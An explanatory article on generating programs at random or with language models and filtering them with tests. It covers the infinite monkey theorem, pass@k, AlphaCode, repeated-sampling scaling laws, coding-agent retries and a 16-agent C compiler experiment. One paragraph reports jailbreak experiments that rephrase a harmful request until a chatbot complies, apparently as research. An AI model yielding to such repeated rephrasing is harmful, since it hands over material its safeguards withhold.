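# Can many machines produce working software by generating programs at random and keeping those that pass tests?

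## What does the infinite monkey theorem say, and how does it apply to software?

The infinite monkey theorem is the result in probability theory that a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. "Almost surely" means "with probability 1", and the monkey stands for any device that produces an endless string of random characters. The French mathematician Émile Borel used the image in 1913, and the British astronomer Arthur Eddington used it in 1928, to convey how improbable certain physical events are, such as all the gas in a vessel drifting back into one half of it.

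Programs are texts, so the theorem applies to them too. This suggests that someone who doesn't know how to write a program could still get one by having many machines generate programs at random, running each against some tests, and keeping any that pass. The general method is called generate-and-filter, and each complete attempt to be accepted or rejected is called a candidate program. *Monkey Business*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, treats language models as the monkeys. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated many candidates and discarded those that failed a few example tests.

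### The proof, for one short word

Suppose the typewriter has 50 keys and the target is the word "return". The monkey hits each correct letter with probability 1/50. The keystrokes are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the monkey types all six letters correctly on average once in 50^6 (15,625,000,000) tries.

If the monkey types one block of six letters after another, the chance that n blocks all miss is (1 − 1/50^6)^n. That chance is about 0.9999 after a million blocks, 0.53 after 10 billion and 0.0017 after 100 billion. Because the number in brackets is slightly less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero as n grows, so with enough blocks the chance of total failure falls below any positive level. This proves the theorem for every finite text, since each has some chance above zero of appearing in a block of the same length. The result is the same whether one monkey types n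 blocks or n monkeys type one block each.

In practice, n must be very large. With K keys and a text of L characters, the expected wait is about K^L keystrokes. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), Woodcock and Falletta calculated the odds for 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the living population, each pressing one of 30 keys every second for the 10^100 years until the heat death of the universe. A single chimpanzee has about a 5 percent chance of typing "bananas" in a working life of some 30 years. The whole population, with each chimpanzee replaced when it dies, would almost certainly type "I chimp, therefore I am" before the universe ends. Its chance of typing the children's book *Curious George*, which has about 1,800 words, is about 6.4 × 10^−15043.

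### Why blind typing does not produce programs

Source code can use any of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, counting capitals, digits, punctuation and the space. A text of 400 characters, perhaps ten or fifteen lines of code, can therefore take 95^400 forms, or about 10^791.

Faster computers would not close that gap. If every proton in the observable universe (about 10^80 of them) were a computer trying 10^20 candidates per second, together they would try about 3 × 10^207 candidates in Woodcock and Falletta's 10^100 years. The chance that any particular 400-character program would be among them is less than one in 10^583. The theorem guarantees success only with unlimited time, so it offers no practical way to produce a particular program of that length.

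Unlike *Hamlet*, which is one text, a programming task has many right answers, sometimes surprisingly many. Shape of Code's *How many ways of programming the same specification?* (2013) looked at entries to a programming competition where the task was to start from a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and count the steps until it reaches 1. The 63,823 entries written in C contained 6,301 different programs, ignoring comments and variable names. Some of those were wrong, but that still leaves a few thousand ways to do this small task.

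One correct program can also easily be turned into an unlimited number of others. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) describes one way to do this, which is to insert a string that the program never uses. The wrapper around the string takes 12 characters, and almost anything can go inside. Padding a correct program from 100 characters to 400 therefore leaves 288 characters for the contents of the string. If 93 of the 95 characters can appear freely there, this produces 93^288, or about 10^567, different correct programs.

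Padding allows 10^567 correct texts, but there are 10^791 possible texts, so only about one in 10^224 is correct. The monkey still has to type the 100 working characters and the 12 wrapper characters correctly, which happens less than once in 10^221 tries. Padding doesn't improve these odds because it adds wrong texts at least as fast as correct ones. Renaming variables or reordering independent lines would create more correct versions, but these changes would have to multiply the number of correct texts by about 10^200 to make a practical difference.

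A monkey that typed only valid C would have much better odds, but it would still hit one of the padded correct programs less than once in 10^190 tries. In *How Many C Programs Are There?*, Regehr set a minimum on the number of valid programs of a given length by counting those that only declare variables. A reader raised that minimum by counting otherwise empty programs with a string of random characters between the braces. On the reader's count, at least one 400-character text in about 10^33 is valid C, though the programs counted do nothing.

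### Two premises

Suppose, though, that something could produce candidates far better than a monkey can. The argument for building software this way then rests on two premises:

1. If the machines produce enough candidate programs, at least one of them will be correct.
2. A test suite will identify it.

The infinite monkey theorem supports the claim that a correct program will turn up, but not that anyone will be able to identify it. A reader can identify *Hamlet* by comparing the typed pages with a printed copy. Testers usually have no correct program to compare against, since having one would make generating another unnecessary, so they have to judge each program by how it behaves.

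*Infinite-Monkey Theorem*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, points out that the monkeys will also produce every possible *incorrect* version of *Hamlet*. It also says that programmers cite the theorem half-seriously to justify brute force, as if any technical challenge would become easy ("a one-banana problem") with enough resources.

### A small function and three tests

A specification is a statement of what the program must do, in words, in code or in formal logic. Here is one in words: given a list of whole numbers, return every number in it that is greater than zero, in any order. In the language Python a correct program fits on one line of 50 characters:

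`def positives(xs): return [x for x in xs if x > 0]`

A test is an input together with a rule for judging the program's output, and a test suite is a finite set of tests. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to the computer scientist William Howden in 1978. Howden's examples of oracles, in a 1981 passage quoted by the software testing site DevelopSense, include tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of the requirements. An oracle can also be a person looking at the screen, or another program already known to be right.

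The oracle for the small function is a stored answer that the output must match exactly. The table lists three tests and the results for two candidates.

| Input | Stored answer | Candidate A: keeps numbers above 1 | Candidate B: keeps numbers above 0, then sorts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, −1, 2] | [3, 2] | [3, 2], pass | [2, 3], fail |
| [−4, −5] | [] | [], pass | [], pass |
| [8, 6] | [8, 6] | [8, 6], pass | [6, 8], fail |

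Candidate A is wrong. Given the list [1, 5], it drops the 1 and returns [5]. It passes anyway because no test contains a 1. A wrong program that passes the check is a false positive.

Candidate B is correct because the specification allows any order, so [2, 3] and [3, 2] are both valid. The candidate fails because the test writer stored only one valid answer and required an exact match. A correct program that fails the tests is a false negative.

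The two mistakes have different causes. A bad oracle rejected candidate B, and a comparison that ignores order would fix that. The oracle judged all three of candidate A's outputs correctly, but none of the tests included the number 1. Adding [1, 5] as a fourth test would catch candidate A, but not a program that drops numbers above a million. Some such gap always remains, and how much a pass is worth given that gap is a large, separate question.

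Barr and colleagues describe oracles more formally by comparing them with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right by the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The oracle that rejected candidate B's right behavior was therefore incomplete. Barr and colleagues say that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that the ground truth is unattainable in all but the most trivial cases. They also observe that working programmers write test plans but don't often write specifications, so the stored answers frequently come from somebody's unwritten idea of what the program should do.

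### How common are the near misses?

Candidate A differs from the correct program by one character, a 1 in place of a 0. A random typist is equally likely to produce either program. Of the ten programs that differ only in that digit, two pass the test suite, but only one is correct. For every correct copy of the 50-character line, the monkeys will type on average 4,700 versions with exactly one wrong character (50 positions, with 94 wrong keys at each).

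Most of those slips don't hurt the argument, because the program won't run and even a weak test will reject it. The troublesome ones leave a program that runs but gives wrong answers. Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas measured how often that happens in *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing* (2012). They made single random changes to small working programs in ten languages, producing 261,667 altered programs. Of these, 60,126 compiled and ran to the end. Among those that ran, 18,256 gave the original output and 41,870 (16 percent of all the altered programs) gave a different one, so wrong programs outnumbered right ones by more than two to one.

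How often a small error leaves a program running but wrong depends heavily on the kind of error. When Spinellis and colleagues raised or lowered a whole number in the code by one, which is the difference between candidate A and the correct program, about 60 percent of the altered programs ran and gave wrong output, averaged over the languages. When they replaced a random character, about 5 percent did. These were deliberate edits to short textbook programs, so the percentages would probably differ somewhat for other code. Still, they show that many programs close to a correct one run but give wrong output, and a filter has to distinguish these from the correct one.

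### A case where it worked

Blind search with a simple test has worked in at least one setting. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin wanted to find the shortest possible machine code for small functions. Massalin's program took an existing piece of machine code and generated every combination of instructions from a chosen set, starting at length one and working up. It ran each combination on some test inputs to check whether the outputs matched those of the original. The program searched in order instead of at random, but like the theorem's monkey, it used no knowledge of what good code looks like.

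One target was the function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Massalin picked the first three test inputs, −1000, 0 and 456, by hand to quickly eliminate the most common useless programs, such as those that always return the same answer or return their input unchanged. Programs that passed were then tested on every integer from −1024 to 1024. The search found a version with four instructions, compared with nine from an ordinary compiler.

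The speed of the test made this possible. An earlier version of the program compared candidates with the original by logical analysis. It tested about 40 candidates per second and could only search sequences of up to three instructions. Running candidates on test inputs raised the rate to 50,000 per second, and the search reached sequences of 12 instructions in several hours. The program also skipped sequences known to be equivalent to shorter ones. Massalin hand-checked the sequences that passed and reported not yet finding an incorrect one. Cox (2008), in a post also titled *Superoptimizer*, cautions that passing the test does not guarantee an exact match, though the sequences that pass usually do match.

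Massalin had two advantages that most software projects lack. The programs were tiny, so exhaustive search was feasible and a person could verify the results. The original code also served as an oracle that supplied the right answer for any input, so Massalin could run thousands of tests without working out any answers by hand. Even so, the search became impractical at around a dozen instructions, because it tried every sequence, including nonsensical ones.

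Unlike a monkey, a language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it puts most of its probability on plausible code. According to the figures in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, one recent OpenAI model gave the correct next token (a word or a fragment of one) a geometric average probability of about 0.47 on code held out from its training. A monkey has a 1 in 95 chance of getting even a single character right.

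## How many attempts does it take to get one correct program?

The number of attempts depends mostly on p, the chance that a single attempt is correct. For a monkey typing one particular 400-character program, p is about 1 in 10^791. For a language model, p can be large enough to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises with tests. On three example exercises printed in the paper, Codex's chance of passing the tests in one attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

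### The chance of at least one success

Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the model starts afresh each time without knowing about its other attempts or their test results. As with the monkey's blocks of letters, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the exercise with p = 0.005, 10 attempts give a 5 percent chance of at least one success, 100 give 39 percent and 1,000 give 99.3 percent. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 200 here, but reaching a 95 percent chance of success takes about 3/p, or 600. Reaching 95 percent takes 17 attempts for the exercise with p = 0.17 and two for the one with p = 0.9.

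### Estimating it with pass@k

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers have to estimate the chance of success from a sample. The obvious way is to run k attempts on each problem and record whether any of them passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n, and count the number that pass, c. They then work out what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts contain at least one that passed:

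pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from the 10, and 56 of those choices contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 0.49. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. It in effect puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so a group of three can include the same failure twice, which makes the estimate too low on average.

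If the tests are right, pass@k estimates solve coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Reaching that share in practice requires running the tests on all k candidates. Someone who has to choose a few candidates without those tests will usually solve fewer problems.

Codex solved 28.8 percent of the exercises with one attempt and 70.2 percent with 100. Extra attempts help only if they differ, and the main way to make them differ is to raise the model's "temperature" setting, which makes it choose less likely tokens more often. For one of the smaller models Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

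### AlphaCode: a million attempts, ten submissions

DeepMind pushed the number of attempts much further the following year. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a system for programming contests, where each problem comes with one or two example tests and the organizers judge submissions on hidden ones. Contests penalize wrong submissions, so the researchers allowed the system only ten per problem. It worked as follows:

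1. They trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of code from the website GitHub, and then on contest problems with both correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The model generated up to a million candidates for each new problem, half in Python and half in C++. To get more variety, the researchers put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
3. The system ran every candidate on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99 percent of them, though it could still leave tens of thousands. On roughly a tenth of the problems, no candidate passed.
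4. A second model wrote new test inputs, and the system grouped together the surviving programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The inputs in step 4 don't need known correct outputs, because they are used only to avoid wasting submissions on programs that behave identically. Starting with the largest group worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

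With ten submissions, the best system solved 21.0 percent of the validation problems when it chose from 1,000 candidates, 26.2 percent from 10,000, 31.8 percent from 100,000 and 34.2 percent from a million. The last tenfold increase added less than half as many percentage points as either of the earlier ones. In ten simulated contests on the site Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3 percent of participants.

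The filter was essential, because when Li and colleagues instead picked ten candidates at random, the share of problems solved stayed flat no matter how many candidates the model had generated. Training on the GitHub code helped more than a hundredfold increase in attempts did. A smaller version of the model that was not trained on the GitHub code solved 10.5 percent of problems by choosing from 100,000 candidates, while one that was trained on it solved 12.4 percent by choosing from only 1,000. Even so, a million attempts is a lot for a short program, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the number needed might grow exponentially with the program's length.

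### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, set out to measure how solve coverage grows with the number of attempts. They gave models the same prompt again and again and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They used five sets of problems, two of which tested programming:

- **CodeContests**, the collection of contest problems that DeepMind had built for AlphaCode. Models made 10,000 attempts at each problem.
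- **SWE-bench Lite**, 300 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. The model has to edit an existing codebase so that its tests pass. One attempt is a whole session of searching and editing, so the researchers stopped at 250.

On SWE-bench Lite, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Some of the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results, but removing the affected issues made little difference. On CodeContests, Google's small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent of the problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

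Brown and colleagues also tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The infinite monkey theorem still applies to Pythia if it gives every text a chance above zero, and 10,000 failures don't prove that a correct program's chance is zero. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 10,000 times in a row 37 percent of the time.

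More attempts cost more money, but a cheap model can make several attempts for less than the price of one by an expensive model. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite using the same agent software and the prices of the time:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost per attempt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $0.0072 | $10.80 |
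| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $0.13 | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $0.17 | $51 |

Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved more issues than one attempt by either rival, for less than a third of the price. Each additional solved issue costs more as the number of attempts grows. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues would cost $540. The first five attempts cost about 12 cents per solved issue, while the next 245 cost about $6.70 for each additional one.

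Whether a smaller or larger model does better with the same amount of computation depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 this way, the smaller one always did better on the two sets of math word problems, but the larger one was almost always ahead on the programming problems in CodeContests.

### Why 10,000 attempts solved 7 percent of the problems instead of 86

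Gemma-2B solved 10 of the 140 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues used, far fewer than the formula predicts if every problem has the same p. Its success rate was 0.02 percent, so p would be 0.0002. The share solved after 10,000 attempts would then be 1 − 0.9998^10,000, or about 86 percent, which is about 121 problems.

The formula is right, but 0.0002 is an average over problems of very different difficulty. The model made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 problems, or 1.4 million in all. At an average rate of 0.0002, about 280 attempts were correct, all on the same ten problems. That is an average of about 28 correct programs for each of those ten and none for the other 130.

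Suppose p were 0.0028 for those ten problems and zero for the rest. The average would still be 0.0002, but 10,000 attempts on each problem would almost certainly solve all ten and could not solve any others. Most of the successes would be redundant, since a problem only needs to be solved once.

In general, for a given average p and more than one attempt, any variation in difficulty between problems lowers coverage. Codex, for example, solved 70.2 percent of the 164 HumanEval exercises with a hundred attempts at each. If every exercise had had the average p of 0.288, it would almost certainly have solved all of them.

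### Where the power law comes from

Problems don't really divide into ten possible ones and 130 impossible ones. If they did, coverage would rise quickly and then stop, whereas most of the curves that Brown and colleagues measured keep climbing over several orders of magnitude. They found that many of the curves roughly fit the formula

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the set of problems. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides the left-hand side by the same factor. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved.

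Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. On 128 math problems, they found that the chance of failure did fall exponentially on each problem, but the average across problems followed a power law.

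They again explain this by how much the problems vary in difficulty. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and probably hasn't solved those whose p is well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, and how quickly it shrinks depends on how many very hard problems there are.

Suppose p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is spread evenly across the problems, with as many between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. The expected share still unsolved after k attempts at each problem is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10 percent of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1 percent and 999 leave 0.1 percent. If every problem instead had p = 0.5, which is the same average, nine attempts would leave only 0.2 percent unsolved.

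Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the number of attempts implies a density of this form near zero. If problems are spread evenly, b = 1. When b is smaller, more problems are nearly impossible and progress is slower. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

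Experiments in which researchers vary a harmful request until a chatbot complies offer a check on this explanation. The success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. Every request eventually worked on that model, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law to predict how many attempts a set of problems will need, by fitting a curve to the spread of p and extrapolating from it. On artificial data, their method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. But 10,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem with p of one in a billion from one with p = 0, so any such forecast depends on a guess about the hardest problems.

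### How many attempts do contest programs need now?

OpenAI repeated the AlphaCode approach in 2024 with a much stronger model. Its paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi, a version of the o1 model, entered the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, grouped them by behavior and ranked them with the help of a learned scoring function.

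The model scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Submitting fifty candidates chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later lifted the limit and submitted all 10,000 candidates, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the selection method missed many of them.

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions, chosen from only 1,024 candidates. OpenAI used a crude selection method, submitting the candidates on which the model had spent the most computation. But o3 had learned to do some of the filtering itself, often by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two programs' outputs before giving its answer.

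Models whose weights anyone can download have followed the same path:

- **IOI 2025:** *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a pipeline much like o1-ioi's, which submits one program from each group in turn until it reaches the limit of 50. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-medal score of 439.28 within 2,000 generations and 507.66 within 5,000.
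- **ICPC World Finals 2025:** On this university contest, the Nemotron-Cascade 2 model solved 10 of the 12 problems with up to 1,000 candidates for each. Eight of them took no more than 100 submissions.

These numbers are far below AlphaCode's million attempts, though the problems differ and each attempt is now much longer. AlphaCode's model could write at most 768 tokens per attempt, while some models in the 2025 IOI pipeline could write 120,000, most of them reasoning.

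The strongest recent result comes from attempts that build on earlier ones rather than independent attempts. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes a method that generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them over several rounds. It raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI from 291 to 468. A larger model scored 535.4 on the 2026 IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits, while the best human scored 498.27.

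### What do repeated attempts add for coding agents?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. It can correct many of its mistakes within one attempt, but starting again from scratch still helps. The first row of the table comes from *SWE-agent* (2024). The next two come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. The last comes from *CUA-SWE* (2026), which includes 29 tasks that involve building games.

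| Model | Tasks | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite | 17.9% | 32.7% in 6 attempts |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% in 5 attempts |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% in 5 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Games | 37.9% | 62.1% in 3 attempts |

These issues also vary in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 76.2 percent of them at least once in five attempts and 49.1 percent every time. If it had a 63.5 percent chance on every issue, those figures would be 99 percent and 10 percent. The agent solves about half the issues reliably and fails about a quarter every time, so repetition helps only with the remaining quarter. GPT-6 Astra solved six more games on its second attempt and one more on its third.

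These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, which a working programmer wouldn't have. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, measured how much of the gain remains without those tests. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b make four attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Picking one of the four at random solved 57.2 percent of the issues, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have solved 71.5 percent. Their best selection method, which looks for agreement between the attempts and runs no tests, solved 62.4 percent, a little over a third of the possible gain.

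Other selection methods have helped by varying amounts. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict how each candidate would do on the tests, and using it to pick from eight attempts raised the share of issues solved from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a model compared three of its own attempts and chose one, which raised scores by only 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench.

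The cost per attempt has also gone up since 2024, because agents now do more work in each one. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) puts the price of ten attempts with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $2.88 per issue. Sometimes restarting from the middle of an earlier attempt cut this to $2.38 without reducing the share of issues solved.

The strongest agents have little to gain from repeated attempts on easier tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a comparison called HarnessTax in which the best combination of model and software solved 97.8 percent of its attempts on a sample of 30 SWE-bench Lite tasks, so repetition could add at most about two points.

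Many programming jobs don't simply pass or fail, though. One program can be faster or more accurate than another, and repeated attempts are then a way to get a better one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a simple model of this. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about μ + σ√(2 ln N) when N is large, so the best score rises very slowly as attempts are added. Calculated without this approximation, the best score averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

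Their experiments showed the same slowdown. On 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, the best of 50 independent agents achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that the best of 100 did. The formula also explains why repetition did little for the stronger model they tried, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores were high but varied little from run to run, making σ small.

Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten agents, sharing notes within each team, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The gap was widest where single agents rarely succeeded. On one such task, which involved writing mathematics in a form a computer can check, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of the ten teams scored 54.8.

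## Does the number of attempts grow exponentially with the length of the program?

AlphaCode's programs were short, often about 20 lines. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the results astonishing but compared the method to monkeys typing *Hamlet*, because even with remarkably good training AlphaCode needed a great many candidates. Davis reasoned that if 20 lines took a million candidates, 200 lines, a standard length for a second-year computer science assignment, might take 10^60, but added that only an experiment could show whether this was right.

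Davis also objected that the method depends on ready-made tests. Programming contestants find the example inputs and outputs helpful, but could usually manage without them. Davis estimated that AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without examples to filter by.

### Where 10^60 comes from

The estimate treats a 200-line program as ten 20-line pieces that must all be correct in the same attempt. If each piece has a one in a million chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is (10^−6)^10, or 10^−60. This assumes the model gets each line right about half the time, because 2^20 is about a million.

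The table shows how many attempts one success takes on average if every line has the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance that a line is right | 20 lines | 200 lines | 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 10^60 | 10^602 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.4 billion | 10^91 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 7.5 | 540 million |
| 99.9% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

So Davis is right that the number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the program if the model's accuracy is fixed. But a model that gets lines wrong a tenth as often can write a program ten times as long in about the same number of attempts.

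The lines of a real program aren't independent. A model that has picked the right algorithm will probably get most of the lines that carry it out right, so the table probably overstates the number of attempts. Large programs would still take far too many. At 99.9 percent accuracy per line, a 100,000-line program would take about 10^43 attempts. To have an even chance of writing it perfectly in a single attempt, a model could average only one mistake in about 144,000 lines.

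This assumes that a single attempt must get the whole program right. Suppose instead that the 200 lines divide into ten parts of 20 lines, each with its own tests. At AlphaCode's rate, the first part takes a million attempts. The machines then keep it and start on the next one, so the whole program takes ten million attempts instead of a million to the tenth power. A program twice as long takes only twice as many attempts.

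This saving requires a person or machine to divide up the program, decide what each part must do and find a test for each part. The tests also have to be very reliable. If a part that passes its tests is correct 95 percent of the time, ten such parts are all correct only 60 percent of the time, and a hundred are all correct less than 1 percent of the time.

### Cumulative selection

The biologist Richard Dawkins made a similar calculation in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to correct a common misunderstanding of evolution. He imagined a monkey at a typewriter with 27 keys (the capital letters and a space bar) that has to type a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible strings.

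Dawkins then wrote a program that starts with a random string, makes many copies of it with occasional errors, keeps whichever copy most resembles the target, and repeats. In one run it reached the target in 43 generations. Dawkins called this cumulative selection, as opposed to the single-step selection of the monkey, which has to type the whole target correctly in one attempt.

Cumulative selection is fast because the test gives partial credit. A string with 15 correct letters scores higher than one with 14, so the program can keep each lucky error and build on it. If the monkey could check each letter separately, it would need an average of 27 keystrokes per letter, or 756 for the whole phrase. If it could only check whether the whole phrase was right, a string with 27 correct letters would score the same as one with none, and the monkey would again need about 10^40 tries.

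Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in one respect, because evolution has no target phrase. Programmers don't have the finished text either, but they can count how many tests a program passes. That count is a rougher guide than the number of matching letters, because a program might pass 90 of 100 tests and still need a complete redesign to pass the other ten.

Cumulative selection also works less well when parts interact. Suppose one part of a program saves 5 March as "05/03", and another part, which puts the month first, reads it as 3 May. Each part can pass its own tests while the program gets the date wrong. Or suppose both parts use an old format and a better one is available. Changing either part alone breaks the program, so a process that keeps only improvements rejects each change, even though making both together would help. The number of possible interactions also grows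 faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment at Anthropic that took this approach much further. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted one for the language C that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He gave the job to 16 coding agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model. The agents had no internet access, and Carlini specified some features of the design but not how to build it.

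Over two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust. This cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per finished line. The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 per finished line. If a line of code takes 10 or 15 tokens, they wrote roughly a hundred tokens for each one that ended up in the compiler. That is a lot of waste, but far less than the 10^43 complete attempts that the one-throw calculation gives for a program of this length.

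The agents worked on one shared codebase, and a simple system of locks kept them from doing the same job twice:

1. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. One file, for example, might claim the job of parsing "if" statements. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software Git forced the second to pick another.
2. The agent did the work in its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes, sent the result to the shared copy and deleted the text file.
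3. A new session started with no memory of the last one, read the notes that earlier sessions had left, and picked another task.

No agent managed the others. Each one usually took whatever seemed the next most obvious problem.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests. The agents would do whatever passed the tests, so the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Carlini gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that checked whether open-source programs built properly, and added tests after noticing new kinds of mistakes. To save time, an agent could run a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run so it could tell when it had broken something. Different agents had different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

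Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter regression checks, which rerun existing tests on every change and block any change that makes them fail. The checks preserve working features, much as Dawkins's program keeps the copy with the most correct letters. Without them, the agents could lose progress as fast as they made it.

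### Splitting up the Linux kernel

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

The Linux kernel was harder because it was a single test with no partial credit. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

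Carlini got around this with GCC, an established C compiler that already handles the kernel correctly. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the source. This replaced a single pass-or-fail test of the whole kernel with many smaller tests, so different agents could fix different bugs in different files.

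After the agents had fixed the individual files, some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and Carlini needed another round of systematic narrowing to find them. Searching pairs is a much bigger task than searching single files, because 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs.

The method also depended on having GCC. A team building something with no existing working version can't swap in correct parts like this and must test the pieces another way.

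### How good was the compiler?

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so passing the suites alone would not have shown that the new compiler could.

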